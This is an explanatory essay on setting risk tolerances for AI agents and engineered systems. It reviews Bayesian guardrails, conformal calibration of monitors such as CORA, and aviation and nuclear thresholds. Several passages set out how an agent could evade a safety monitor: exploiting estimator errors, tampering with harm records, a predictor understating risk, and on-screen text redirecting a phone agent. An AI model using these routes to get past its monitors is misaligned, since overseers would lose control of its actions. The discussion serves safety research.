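A system can consider several theories of how the world behaves, rather than a set of possibilities around one estimate, and use data to determine which theories remain plausible. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that rejects an action if its probability of harm exceeds a threshold under any sufficiently plausible theory.

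Each theory starts with a prior probability, which the system updates by Bayes' rule as data arrive. The guardrail keeps theory i if

P(i | data) ≥ w × (combined probability of i and all more probable theories)

where w is a cut-off between 0 and 1. For example, suppose three theories have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and give an action a 0.1%, 2% and 30% chance of harm. The weighted average is 1.9%. With w = 0.1, the guardrail drops the third theory and uses a risk of 2%. With w = 0.01, it keeps all three and uses 30%. At a tolerance of 5%, the action passes under the first setting and fails under the second.

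The bound is

P(harm | true theory) ≤ highest P(harm | theory) among the theories kept

The guarantee holds at every step and for every action at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, if w is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. The proof uses 1 divided by the current probability of the true theory. On average this quantity never rises as data arrive, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. Unless that happens, the true theory stays in the kept set, so the highest risk in the set is at least the true risk.

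The bound covers every action, so choosing among many candidates doesn't weaken it. It also holds when the distribution of the data changes, including when the agent's own actions change it, as long as one of the theories describes those changes correctly and had a prior probability above zero.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an "exploding bandit", a simulated machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features add to an arm's average reward. Each of the 1,024 possible lists corresponds to a theory, and all are equally likely at the start. The agent pulls an arm, sees a noisy reward and updates its beliefs. If the reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is the average reward of a typical best arm, so pulling such an arm causes an explosion about half the time. The agent's pursuit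 of reward therefore conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true theory | near zero for strict thresholds, high at 10% | generally higher than with the average |
| Average over theories | zero for strict thresholds, frequent for looser ones | generally lower than with the true theory |
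| Cautious, w near 0 | few | low, because it rejects almost every arm |
| Cautious, w near 1 | frequent, because it rarely rejects | higher at first, then limited by early deaths |

Even the guardrail with perfect knowledge had many deaths at a threshold of 10%, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps compounds to 93%. For intermediate values of w, the cautious guardrail performed much like the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward.

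The theorem doesn't help in choosing a middling value of w. With 1,024 equally likely theories, it guarantees nothing when w is above one in 1,000, and a 95% guarantee requires w to be below about one in 20,000, which is low enough to reject nearly everything.

Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the guardrail overestimated the true risk when an agent chose arms at random. For large w, it did so more often than the theorem guaranteed, but mostly for the less dangerous arms. For arms with a 50% chance of exploding, it usually underestimated the risk. A guardrail can therefore meet the guarantee overall and still underestimate the risk of the actions that a reward-seeking agent prefers.

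In practice, a neural network would have to approximate the theories' probabilities, and the proof doesn't cover the network's errors. Bengio and colleagues say it is an open problem how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

The guardrail can partly close one kind of loophole, tampering with the record of harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the system records it. Their predictions match while the recorder works, so the guardrail keeps both if w is small enough. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper. After a successful attempt, the records would favour the second theory, which is wrong.

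### Later work on cautious predictors

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) develops the guardrail into a proposed system called Scientist AI, which predicts and explains but pursues no goals of its own. Scientist AI estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. It can also reject questions whose premise is almost impossible, because a probability conditional on an event with zero probability is undefined.

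A predictor might understate risks to bring about some outcome. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a suitable training process makes this unlikely. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such coordination is rare among the predictors that training could start from, and training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Under assumptions about this rarity and the training process, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

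The proof does not cover unintentional errors caused by a lack of data or computing power. An agent that looks for errors can exploit these as easily as deliberate ones, so the result protects against a predictor that schemes, but not against an agent that uses the predictor and seeks out its mistakes.

Their guardrail also uses a different kind of limit. It compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), when the system gives an answer and when it withholds it, and blocks the answer if giving it raises the log-odds too much. This accounts for the danger of doing nothing, which a plain tolerance can miss. But it limits only the change in risk, not the level. Raising the probability of harm from one in a million to one in 100,000 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while raising it from 10% to 50% adds only 2.2. A limit of 2.25 would block the first increase and allow the second.

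Another line of work addresses overcaution, which made the guaranteed settings of the bandit guardrail useless. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) builds the caution into the agent. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model of the world also allows rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new scheme and much to lose. If L is 1,000, a scheme with a 0.1% chance of the worst reward is worth about zero even if it otherwise earns the maximum, so the agent prefers a familiar plan worth 0.9.

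When the best value the agent can expect drops to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor, who may be a person or another AI. To learn, it also lets a mentor take over at random times, less and less often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. They also prove that events with a short enough description don't happen for the first time while the agent is in control, so if the mentors avoid such an event, the agent does too.

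In this design, the pessimism is part of what the agent maximises, so there is no separate filter for it to outwit. But the design's safety depends on the mentors, and the theorem doesn't cover unprecedented harms that require a long description. The agent is also a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly.

### Setting the cut-off from held-out cases

Conformal calibration takes a different approach and works even when the risk score is poor. The designer collects cases with known outcomes, which played no part in training the score, and sets the cut-off according to how much harm would have passed. *CORA*, the safeguard for phone-operating agents, uses the largest cut-off τ for which

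(number of harmful cases with a score of at most τ, plus 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where n is the number of calibration cases. The added 1 treats the next, unseen case as if it were harmful and passed. With 999 cases and a tolerance of 1%, the cut-off may let through nine harmful ones, since (9 + 1)/1,000 is 1%.

The probability of a harmful execution in the next case is at most ε if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that the new case could equally well have appeared anywhere among the calibration cases. This guarantee holds however wrong the risk score is. If the score is uninformative, the rule picks a low cut-off and stops more actions. The guarantee also holds when the agent favors actions whose risks are underestimated, provided the calibration cases are actions the agent itself chose to propose, because the count of harmful calibration cases then reflects that preference.

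Even if no harmful case passes, the left-hand side is still 1/(n + 1), so the rule needs

n ≥ 1/ε − 1

A tolerance of 1% requires at least 99 calibration cases, and a tolerance of one in a million requires at least 999,999. With fewer, no cut-off qualifies and the system must stop everything. These minimums are about a third of what the rule of three requires, because the guarantee is weaker and holds only on average over the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. With 99 cases and a cut-off just below the lowest harmful score, the chance that the true rate of harmful executions exceeds 1% can be as high as 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 299 cases with no harmful one let through, about the number the rule of three gives.

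The denominator also matters because the formula counts harmful executions as a share of all proposals, including those the safeguard stops. If only 10% of proposals pass, a 1% limit allows up to 10% of executed actions to be harmful, and an agent that keeps proposing until something passes could cause harm at that rate.

*CORA*'s developers tested the rule on 1,075 cases with a tolerance of 5%. The cut-off was 0.952, the system executed 90% of the proposed actions, and 2.4% of the proposals were both harmful and executed. But the guarantee applied only to the cut-off, and actions it stopped could still be executed after review by a second model, which recommends whether to abort, reconsider or ask the user. Adding this model raised executions by 3.35 percentage points and harmful executions by 3.25, to 5.67%, which exceeds the tolerance. If both results come from the same cases, nearly all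 the additional actions were harmful.

The team also built a benchmark of 150 harmful and 150 harmless phone tasks, separate from the training and calibration data. On the harmful tasks, *CORA* executed 79.8% of steps, compared with 44.4% for AutoGLM, an unprotected agent. But *CORA* didn't reduce the share of all steps that were both harmful and executed, which was 4.4% for *CORA* and 3.6% for AutoGLM. On another group's benchmark, *CORA* caught 76% of the dangerous cases but also flagged 54% of the safe ones.

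### When the cases change

A cut-off calibrated on one mix of apps may fail on another. *CORA* can give more weight to the calibration cases that are more common in actual use. Suppose banking apps make up 10% of the calibration cases but 50% of use. Each banking case gets a weight of 5, and each non-banking case a weight of 0.56. Because the formula has to allow for an unseen case with a weight of 5, a tolerance of 1% now takes at least 495 calibration cases instead of 99. Weighting corrects for how often each app appears, but not for a new version of an app that makes the same action more dangerous. *CORA* doesn't claim that the original guarantee still holds in general.

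Another option is to keep adjusting the cut-off during use. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Günster, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this for simulated robots that learn a score for future constraint violations. The score's average never reaches zero, so a cut-off of zero would be impractical. The algorithm lowers the cut-off when a run's violations exceed a budget and raises it when they stay below. It also stores past failures separately, because a robot that becomes safer would otherwise lose them from its training data and underestimate the risk. This method suits frequent, minor violations. If harm is rare and severe, the algorithm would keep raising the cut-off during a long period without harm, until the first disaster.

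A deliberate search for harmful actions that the monitor scores as low-risk is harder to handle than a change of apps. Suppose that in calibration 0.9% of proposals were harmful but had low scores. If the agent then learns to produce that kind of proposal a fifth of the time, the harm rate rises to about 20% with the same monitor and cut-off. *CORA* defends against one source of such errors, on-screen text that tries to redirect the agent, by fixing the user's goal at the start and treating everything on the screen as evidence instead of instructions. At a fixed cut-off of 0.7, this reduced harmful executions from 5.6% to 1.3%. This defence does not address an agent whose training rewards it for getting past the monitor.

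### A guarantee for each action

An average over cases can hide one very dangerous kind of action. Suppose a medical system with a tolerance of 5% recommends surgery for 2% of patients. If surgery goes badly in 60% of those cases and other treatments go badly in 1%, the overall rate of bad outcomes is 2.2%, which is within the tolerance.

Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, require the limit to hold separately for each action a:

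P(outcome worse than promised | the system chose a) ≤ ε

For each patient, the method lists the diagnoses that remain plausible, then chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome across the list. That worst case is the promised outcome. The actual outcome can be worse than promised only if the true diagnosis is missing from the list, so the method must control how often this happens among the patients who receive each action.

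Each action has its own threshold for how long the list should be, but a longer list can change which action is best. For example, a stricter threshold for surgery moves some borderline patients to other treatments. This changes which patients are in each group, so the thresholds for both groups may no longer fit. Zhu and colleagues therefore calibrate all the thresholds together. They prove that the limit then holds for every action with a finite number of cases, provided the cases are exchangeable.

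In a test on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four actions, at a tolerance of 5%, the new method was the only one that kept the error rate within the limit for every action. It also made fewer critical errors, in which a patient receives a very harmful action. It chose quarantine for 2.7% of patients, an action the earlier methods never chose. Its guaranteed outcomes were slightly worse than those of the best earlier method, which guarantees safety only on average. The stricter guarantee lengthened the average list of plausible diagnoses only from 3.25 to 3.37, but a list with more than three of the four possible diagnoses gives a doctor little information.

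A separate guarantee for each action also needs more data. If a 1% tolerance requires about 99 cases per action, and the system recommends surgery for 2% of patients, the designer needs data from about 5,000 patients. The theory covers only a finite list of actions, so the designer of a robot with continuous controls would have to divide them into steps. The limit still applies to the average risk across everyone who receives the same action, so surgery could be far riskier for some of those patients than for others. Because the cases must be exchangeable, a change in the patients or in the agent's behaviour can break this guarantee too.

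### Limiting how far a new policy can move

Prinster and colleagues deal with the change that an agent causes by adopting a new policy. The agent doesn't know how the world will respond, but it can calculate how likely each policy is to choose each action. Their method starts from a policy known to be within the tolerance and caps how much more likely the new one can make any action:

new probability ∝ min( optimised policy's probability, β × safe policy's probability )

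The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. With β = 2, the cap works like this:

| Action | Safe policy | Optimised policy | Capped policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 10% | 33% |
| Second | 9% | 40% | 60% |
| Third | 1% | 50% | 7% |

The method chooses β by reusing the safe policy's recorded outcomes, weighted as in importance sampling, so a failure of the third action counts 6.7 times. It tries increasing values of β and stops before the weighted failure rate, with an allowance for the unseen next case, exceeds the tolerance. This selection is part of the calibrated procedure, so it doesn't introduce the bias that Prinster and colleagues warn about.

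The cap also limits what an agent can gain by searching for errors. In the example, no action becomes more than 6.7 times as likely as under the safe policy. If the safe policy triggers some unknown fault once in a million decisions, the capped policy triggers it at most 6.7 times in a million, however often the optimised policy would trigger it. This holds only if the agent faces the same situations and the world responds to each action in the same way.

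The guarantee has a correction term:

expected loss ≤ ε + max(ε, B − ε) × s

Here B is the largest possible loss, and s measures the relative change in the chosen β when one recorded case is replaced by another. If B is 1 and s is 1%, the correction adds almost one percentage point. That hardly matters at a tolerance of 20%, but it makes a tolerance of one in 10,000 meaningless. The exact weights also require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations.

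In one experiment, a learner chose which data to collect from three datasets, and up to 20% of its choices could fall outside a permitted region. The method kept the rate within that limit, and in some cases the learner's predictions were more accurate than without the method. In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated molecular design task. Without a limit, over 80% of its proposals became infeasible. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A third experiment used a related method to remove doubtful claims from medical answers, and the share of false claims stayed at or below every target.

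Failures in these experiments were wasted attempts or false claims in stored answers, and the safe policy's records contained many of them. For a hazard that the safe policy has never caused, the weighted record contains no failures at any β. The cap then depends entirely on the allowance for the unseen case, which can be below one in a million only if the records contain at least about a million cases.

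## Should harm be limited by a threshold or given a price?

Every method for keeping within a tolerance assumes that harm should have a limit. A decision-maker could instead put a price on harm and weigh it against benefits, or refuse to accept any probability of it. Suppose a chemical plant earns more by running hotter, but the heat raises the yearly chance of an explosion. With a tolerance of one in 100,000, the operator raises the temperature until the chance reaches that figure. With a price on explosions, the operator stops when another degree would add more to the expected cost of explosions than to earnings. With zero tolerance, the operator cannot run the plant at any temperature that could cause an explosion, which may mean closing it.

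### The case for a price

In expected utility theory, the decision-maker multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and chooses the action with the highest total. Stefánsson points out in *Catastrophic Risk* that this formula does not treat catastrophes specially, since they count only through their effect on the total.

An advantage of pricing harm is that a small change in risk makes only a small difference to an action's score. A tolerance of 1%, by contrast, allows an action with a 0.99% risk and rules out one with a 1.01% risk, even though the two risks are nearly equal.

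The price needn't be proportional to the damage. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, notes that expected loss is not enough for a risk-averse decision-maker, and includes risk aversion in the utility function. A firm that would go bankrupt if it lost a million can therefore treat that loss as far more than 1,000 times as bad as losing 1,000. Paté-Cornell adds that when an AI system supports the decision, its attitude to risk must match the decision-maker's, so people need to be able to see and adjust it.

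Expected utility also has implications that some people find hard to accept. It implies that some probability of human extinction is small enough to accept in exchange for a 0.1% rise in world GDP. In the theory's defence, Stefánsson observes that people will cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, although a car might kill them. The theory also implies that cutting the risk of a catastrophe from 51% to 50% is worth exactly as much as cutting it from 1% to zero.

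### How a free test can make things worse

More strangely, a threshold can make free information reduce the expected benefit. Suppose an action has a benefit of 10 and a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The tolerance is 2%, so the action is allowed. Now suppose a free test can show for certain whether the disaster would happen. In 99 cases out of 100 the result is good, and the action goes ahead. In the remaining case the limit forbids it, and the benefit is zero. The test therefore lowers the expected benefit from 10 to 0.99 × 10 = 9.9.

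The test prevents every disaster, yet a planner who maximises benefit within the limit would pay 0.1 to avoid it. Less accurate tests also appear harmful:

| Test | Action goes ahead | Chance of disaster | Expected benefit | Apparent value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 10 | |
| Detects half of the disasters, no false alarms | 99.5% | 0.5% | 9.95 | −0.05 |
| Detects every disaster, no false alarms | 99% | 0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
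| Detects every disaster, gives an alarm in 40% of cases | 60% | 0 | 6 | −4 |

In the last row, an alarm raises the risk only to 2.5%, but that is enough to exceed the limit.

*Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example in which chance constraints assign a negative value to both sample information and perfect information, with the lower value going to perfect information. The first three rows of the table follow the same pattern. Under expected utility, free information can't have a negative value, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. If the disaster counts as a loss of 500, the action is worth 5 without a test and 9.9 with a perfect test, so the test is worth 4.9.

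Other rules can have the same problem as chance constraints. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, cites a result by Wakker that preferences which depart from expected utility can make people averse to information. But Iskandar also proves that perfect information never has a negative value under one cautious rule that departs from expected utility, which maximises the worst expected benefit over a set of plausible distributions.

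Blau's example started a long argument. Charnes and Cooper answered it the following year in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). Hogan, Morris and Thompson broadened the criticism in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), finding little evidence that people who used chance constraints applied them with the necessary care. Charnes and Cooper replied in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* that the critics had analysed their own simple example wrongly. In *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984), Hogan, Morris and Thompson said the alleged error was a side issue that did not affect their conclusions.

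Jagannathan then tried to bring the two approaches together in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985). He gave the chance-constrained problem a utility function, and information never had negative value in the resulting problem. LaValle objected in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* (1987) that this was no longer the same problem, so the result didn't refute Blau. Jagannathan, in *Response*, offered a counterexample to one of LaValle's claims. *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* then used a numerical example of Jagannathan's to show that the value of information was still difficult to explain within chance-constrained programming.

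The loss of 0.1 in the example is simple arithmetic, but people can dispute whether the planner should have applied the limit again after the test.

### Limiting the whole policy

One reply to Blau is that the limit should apply to the whole policy before anyone knows the test result. The policy "act whatever the test shows" has a 1% chance of disaster, so it stays within the 2% tolerance and keeps its benefit of 10. The test then has a value of zero instead of −0.1. Iskandar defines the value of information this way, letting the decision-maker choose among policies that include ignoring the information.

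This makes the rule consistent, but the policy it selects is hard to defend because, one time in 100, the decision-maker will see that disaster is certain and act anyway. The rule selects this policy because reducing risk below the limit does not improve a policy's ranking. A planner can correct this by ranking the allowed policies by their benefit minus the priced harm. If a disaster is priced at 500, obeying the test scores 9.9 and ignoring it scores 5. The limit then serves as a safeguard in case the price is too low.

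When events unfold in stages, a limit on the whole policy can also forbid an option that would be acceptable on its own. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, analyse an example by Haviv in which a system may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states on average. Half the time, the system randomly enters a branch where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever anyone does. Otherwise, it reaches a choice between earning $10 and $20 per step. The $20 option spends 10% of its time in bad states, which would be within the limit if the system had started at that choice. But averaged with the unlucky branch, the total is 15%, so the limit forbids it.

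Chong and colleagues show that the lower-paid option is the best choice under a modified limit of 5%, because the unlucky branch has used up the rest of the original limit. They concede that this may not satisfy Haviv, because the stricter limit comes from a branch that the system has already ruled out. In other cases, the limit can become unreasonably loose in unlikely branches. They conclude that constraints should cover only what the decision-maker controls.

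A limit on the variance of the total cost can even make a planner lose money on purpose. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives an example in which an unlucky start costs 10 and leads to a total of 20. A lucky start costs nothing, and the planner could then finish with a total of 10, but it spends 20 because equal totals have no variance. Chow and Pavone recommend carrying a remaining risk allowance forward, much as the warehouse robot tracked its remaining tolerance. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) takes the same approach to a dam with a limit on the probability of a bad final state.

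A price does not need to be updated this way. Under the conditions that Chong and colleagues set out, the best plan also maximises reward minus the price of violations, and that price is the same in every state the plan reaches.

### What a limit offers

The strongest practical reason for a limit is that some harms are very hard to price. Tong and colleagues find chance constraints attractive for events such as cascading blackouts and pandemics because their cost is often difficult or even impossible to estimate. If the plant's operator underestimates the cost of an explosion by a factor of 100, a price based on that estimate will allow far too much risk. A limit on the probability of an explosion doesn't depend on the estimate, although whoever chose the limit presumably had some idea of the damage.

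A limit is also easier to audit. An inspector can compare the plant's estimated explosion risk with the limit without knowing how much the extra output is worth. Under a price, the inspector would also have to check the claimed benefits, which the owner has a reason to exaggerate. But the audit is only as reliable as the risk estimate, and when the tolerance is one in 100,000, the plant's own record can't confirm that estimate.

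There is also a moral argument for a limit. An explosion might kill neighbours who receive none of the plant's profit. Under a price, a large enough profit would justify almost any risk to them, whereas a limit caps the risk however profitable the plant becomes. Similar reasoning applies to irreversible harm, such as the loss of a species, if no later gain could make up for it. But any tolerance above zero still exposes the neighbours to some risk for someone else's profit. The argument therefore supports restricting this trade-off, though only zero tolerance would rule it out.

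### The price implied by a tolerance

A tolerance also implies a price, whether or not anyone calculates it. Suppose a planner maximises benefit subject to p ≤ ε, where p is the probability of the hazard. Lagrange's method replaces this with maximising

benefit − μ × (p − ε)

The multiplier μ (mu) is the rate at which the best attainable benefit rises as the tolerance loosens. It is the implied price of harm, meaning the benefit given up per unit of reduction in the probability of harm.

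With a short list of actions, we can calculate the price of each step directly. D and B, from the five actions, can both cause a loss of a million. Tightening the tolerance from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 moves the planner from D to B, which costs 4 units of benefit and lowers the probability of disaster by about one in 10,000:

4 / (0.0001 − 0.000001) ≈ 40,000 per disaster avoided

This is well worth it, since each disaster causes a loss of a million units. Tightening the tolerance further, to one in ten million, moves the planner from B to A. That move gives up 2 units to remove a one-in-a-million risk, which works out to 2 million units per disaster prevented, twice the loss a disaster would cause.

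The fuel merchant can adjust the stock continuously, so the extra stock needed to avoid one shortage rises smoothly as the tolerance tightens. At a tolerance of 1%, one more unit lowers the chance of running out by about 0.27 percentage points, so the merchant pays to store about 375 extra units for each shortage avoided. That rises to about 3,000 units at 0.1% and about 2 million at one in a million.

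The same tolerance can imply very different prices for the same harm. Suppose the merchant has a second depot where demand has a standard deviation of 50 instead of 10. At a tolerance of 1%, avoiding a shortage there takes about 1,900 units of stock. Moving one unit from the second depot to the first would raise the risk at the second by 0.05 percentage points and lower it at the first by 0.27. A planner using one price for shortages at both depots would make the move because it reduces shortages overall, but it would break the 1% limit at the second depot.

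*Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* distinguishes mathematical from economic equivalence, and the merchant's problem shows why the distinction matters. A certain price per shortage leads to the same stock as the 1% limit. But if storage costs double, the limit implies twice that price, even though a shortage harms customers no more than before.

### Zero tolerance

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that no amount of catastrophic failure is "acceptable" in truly safety-critical applications, so they reject any limit above zero for such harm. In reinforcement learning, their field, a common cost limit in the Safety Gymnasium benchmark is 25. They object that using such a limit confuses the problem with a setting of the algorithm, which developers then have to tune for each task.

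To test this, they raised the cost limit of existing methods from 0 to 15. On the easier tasks, the trained robots became significantly less safe without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly, but safety clearly fell. This is good evidence against a cost limit that nobody has connected to actual harm, but it is less relevant to a tolerance chosen as the probability of a particular disaster.

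Existing methods often reach high safety by achieving almost nothing useful. One reason is that some of them devote the whole training update to cutting cost whenever a policy breaks the limit. *SB-TRPO* requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction (75% in the main experiments), which leaves room to improve the reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that, for finite problems, an idealised version of the method converges to the lowest achievable cost and the highest reward possible at that cost.

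The practical version didn't reach zero violations on most tasks:

| Task | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|
| Hopper, speed limit | 100% |
| Car, circle | 99% |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 98% |
| Point robot, pushing | 79% |
| Car, pushing | 71% |
| Point robot, reaching a goal | 68% |
| Car, reaching a goal | 66% |

Some competing methods were safer on the goal tasks, but they mostly earned negative reward. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the robot is in use. A developer who aims for zero violations but gets them in a third of episodes still has to decide how few are acceptable for deployment, which requires a positive tolerance. The 75% is also an adjustable setting, and in Wagner and colleagues' tests a higher fraction made the robots safer while a lower one earned more reward.

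A more basic objection to zero tolerance is that almost every action carries some risk. If the wind on the cable is normally distributed, it could break the cable at any load, so no action counts as safe. If the operator then falls back on the least risky action, even a tiny reduction in risk takes priority over any benefit. This amounts to putting an infinite price on harm, which people who cross a road to collect $10 don't do, since they accept a small risk of being hit.

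Zero tolerance makes more sense for an agent's own conduct. An engineer can build a vehicle that never exceeds a set speed under its own power, but can't guarantee that nobody will ever drive into it.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

One way to soften zero tolerance is to treat small enough probabilities as zero. Lawyers and regulators call such risks *de minimis*, meaning too trivial to consider. Stefánsson describes ignoring them as standard practice in policy and law, and one argument for doing so is that it saves time and money.

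People who price harm may also want to ignore risks below some probability, because a large enough loss can dominate a decision however unlikely it is. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 10¹⁵ units has an expected loss of 1,000 units. The economist Weitzman assumes no limit to how bad a catastrophe can be. The philosopher Broome doubts this, since humanity and its planet are finite. But if Weitzman is right, a cutoff is dangerous, because the risks below it could account for most of the expected harm.

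Small risks add up across separate decisions as well as over one agent's actions. Stefánsson gives the example of a regulator who approves chemicals one at a time because each poses a negligible risk, although the combined risk may not be negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue more generally that people with limited information, memory and foresight who use such cutoffs will take greater risks over time than they would want on reflection.

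An ordinary tolerance also works like a cutoff, so the two-step rule could choose D. Paté-Cornell asks that any decision to ignore a rare but grave event at least be explicit. After disasters, people have defended themselves by saying the event was too unlikely to consider, although the right measures might have limited the losses.

### Precaution and trade-offs

The precautionary principle is an influential rule for catastrophic risks whose probabilities are uncertain. Under the version in the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions require caution even when the benefits of going ahead appear to outweigh the costs.

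Most defenders of the precautionary principle still accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risk and ordinary benefits. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, argues that they need an exception, either for small increases in risk or for risks below a threshold. Without one, the slightest increase in catastrophic risk could outweigh any benefit. Given some weak assumptions, Stefánsson proves that each exception violates a condition that a good rule for choosing policies should meet.

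An exception for small increases in risk can make preferences circular. Suppose a planner ignores any increase of less than 0.1 percentage points. The current policy has a 1% risk of catastrophe, and each of 20 alternatives adds 0.05 points of risk and some benefit to the policy before it. The planner prefers each policy to its predecessor, so the last should be better than the first. But the last has a 2% risk, one point higher than the first, so under the principle the planner must prefer the first.

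An exception for risks below a threshold, which is close to a risk tolerance, avoids the circularity but prevents the planner from judging risks separately. For example, suppose the threshold is 1% and two new products each have an independent 0.6% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each product passes on its own and is worth approving, but their combined risk is about 1.2%, so the principle may forbid approving both. Stefánsson concludes that to apply the threshold properly, a planner would have to simultaneously evaluate every policy or product that will ever come up, which isn't feasible.

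A regulator could divide the threshold among products in advance, as engineers divide a joint risk tolerance among possible failures, but this could rule out a valuable product that narrowly exceeds its share. If the regulator instead sets a price on each unit of probability, it can judge small risks one by one, because expected harms add up. However, a price alone does not limit the total risk.

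Supporters of the precautionary principle can accept these proofs without abandoning it. Steel, a philosopher who defends the principle, reads the proofs as showing which conditions of standard decision theory its supporters must reject. Supporters could also refuse all trade-offs between catastrophic risk and ordinary benefits, as strict zero tolerance requires, but Stefánsson considers that view too implausible for serious discussion.

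## How is a number for the tolerance arrived at?

Someone who rejects zero tolerance still has to choose a number. The simplest method is to look at how often accidents happen now and require new designs to do no worse.

### The aviation figure

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour began this way. In the 1960s, the British regulators who certified Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours, and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of them. As the FAA recounts, they concluded that system faults should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking this total hazard by hazard proved impractical, so they divided it among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions, as the airworthiness federation does:

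one in a million × 10% ÷ 100 = one in a billion

*AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance text, justifies the first step by saying only that it "seems reasonable" for new designs to have no more such accidents than existing ones. The derivation assumes that the existing record is good enough, without estimating what a safer aircraft would cost or giving evidence of what passengers would accept.

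The figure of 100 is also rough. If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, the total would be 0.3 accidents per million hours. The FAA also accepts a calculated probability up to three times the limit as being "on the order of" one in a billion. With that allowance, 300 conditions could add up to 0.9 accidents per million hours, which is nearly the rate for all causes that the regulators started with. This is an extreme case, since many conditions will be well below their limits.

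The FAA gives the number a modest role. Its current guidance says the probabilities are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting one in a billion isn't enough if experience shows the failure can occur. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed under these rules together have had an acceptable safety record. That record is evidence for the rules as a whole, but it can't show how much the number contributed.

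An hourly average can understate a brief risk, so the FAA has a special rule for failures that matter only in one phase of flight. The engineer calculates the probability per flight and divides it by one hour, however long the flight lasts. Suppose a fault has a probability of five in a billion at each landing. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, that would be 0.5 in a billion per hour and would pass, but under the FAA's rule it counts as five in a billion per hour and fails.

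The FAA exempts emergency evacuation equipment from its probability limits because the circumstances of an evacuation vary too much for anyone to work out the probability of a dangerous failure. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

### Two bounds and the region between them

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear safety in Great Britain, works with an upper and a lower bound. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, gives them as one person's risk of death per year:

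| Person at risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | one in 1,000 | one in a million |
| Member of the public | one in 10,000 | one in a million |

Koessler and colleagues quote the public bounds per plant-year, which is a different unit. Someone who lives near two plants, each posing a risk of 0.8 in 10,000, has a total risk of 1.6 in 10,000, which is over the bound even though each plant meets a per-plant limit.

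These bounds also come from precedent. ONR says they were based on "actual industrial information", so it wants engineers to compare them with best estimates of risk. Using deliberately pessimistic estimates would make the bounds stricter than the people who set them intended.

Between the bounds, risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the regulators' shorthand for a duty in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. An operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

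Suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a risk of one in 100,000 per year, and a £2 million filter would halve it. Over 40 years, the filter would prevent

1,000 × 0.000005 × 40 = 0.2 deaths

If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the filter's benefit is £400,000 and its cost is five times that. The operator must fit the filter if "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, but not if it means more than three times. With 10,000 neighbours, the benefit would exceed the cost, and the operator would have to fit the filter under either definition.

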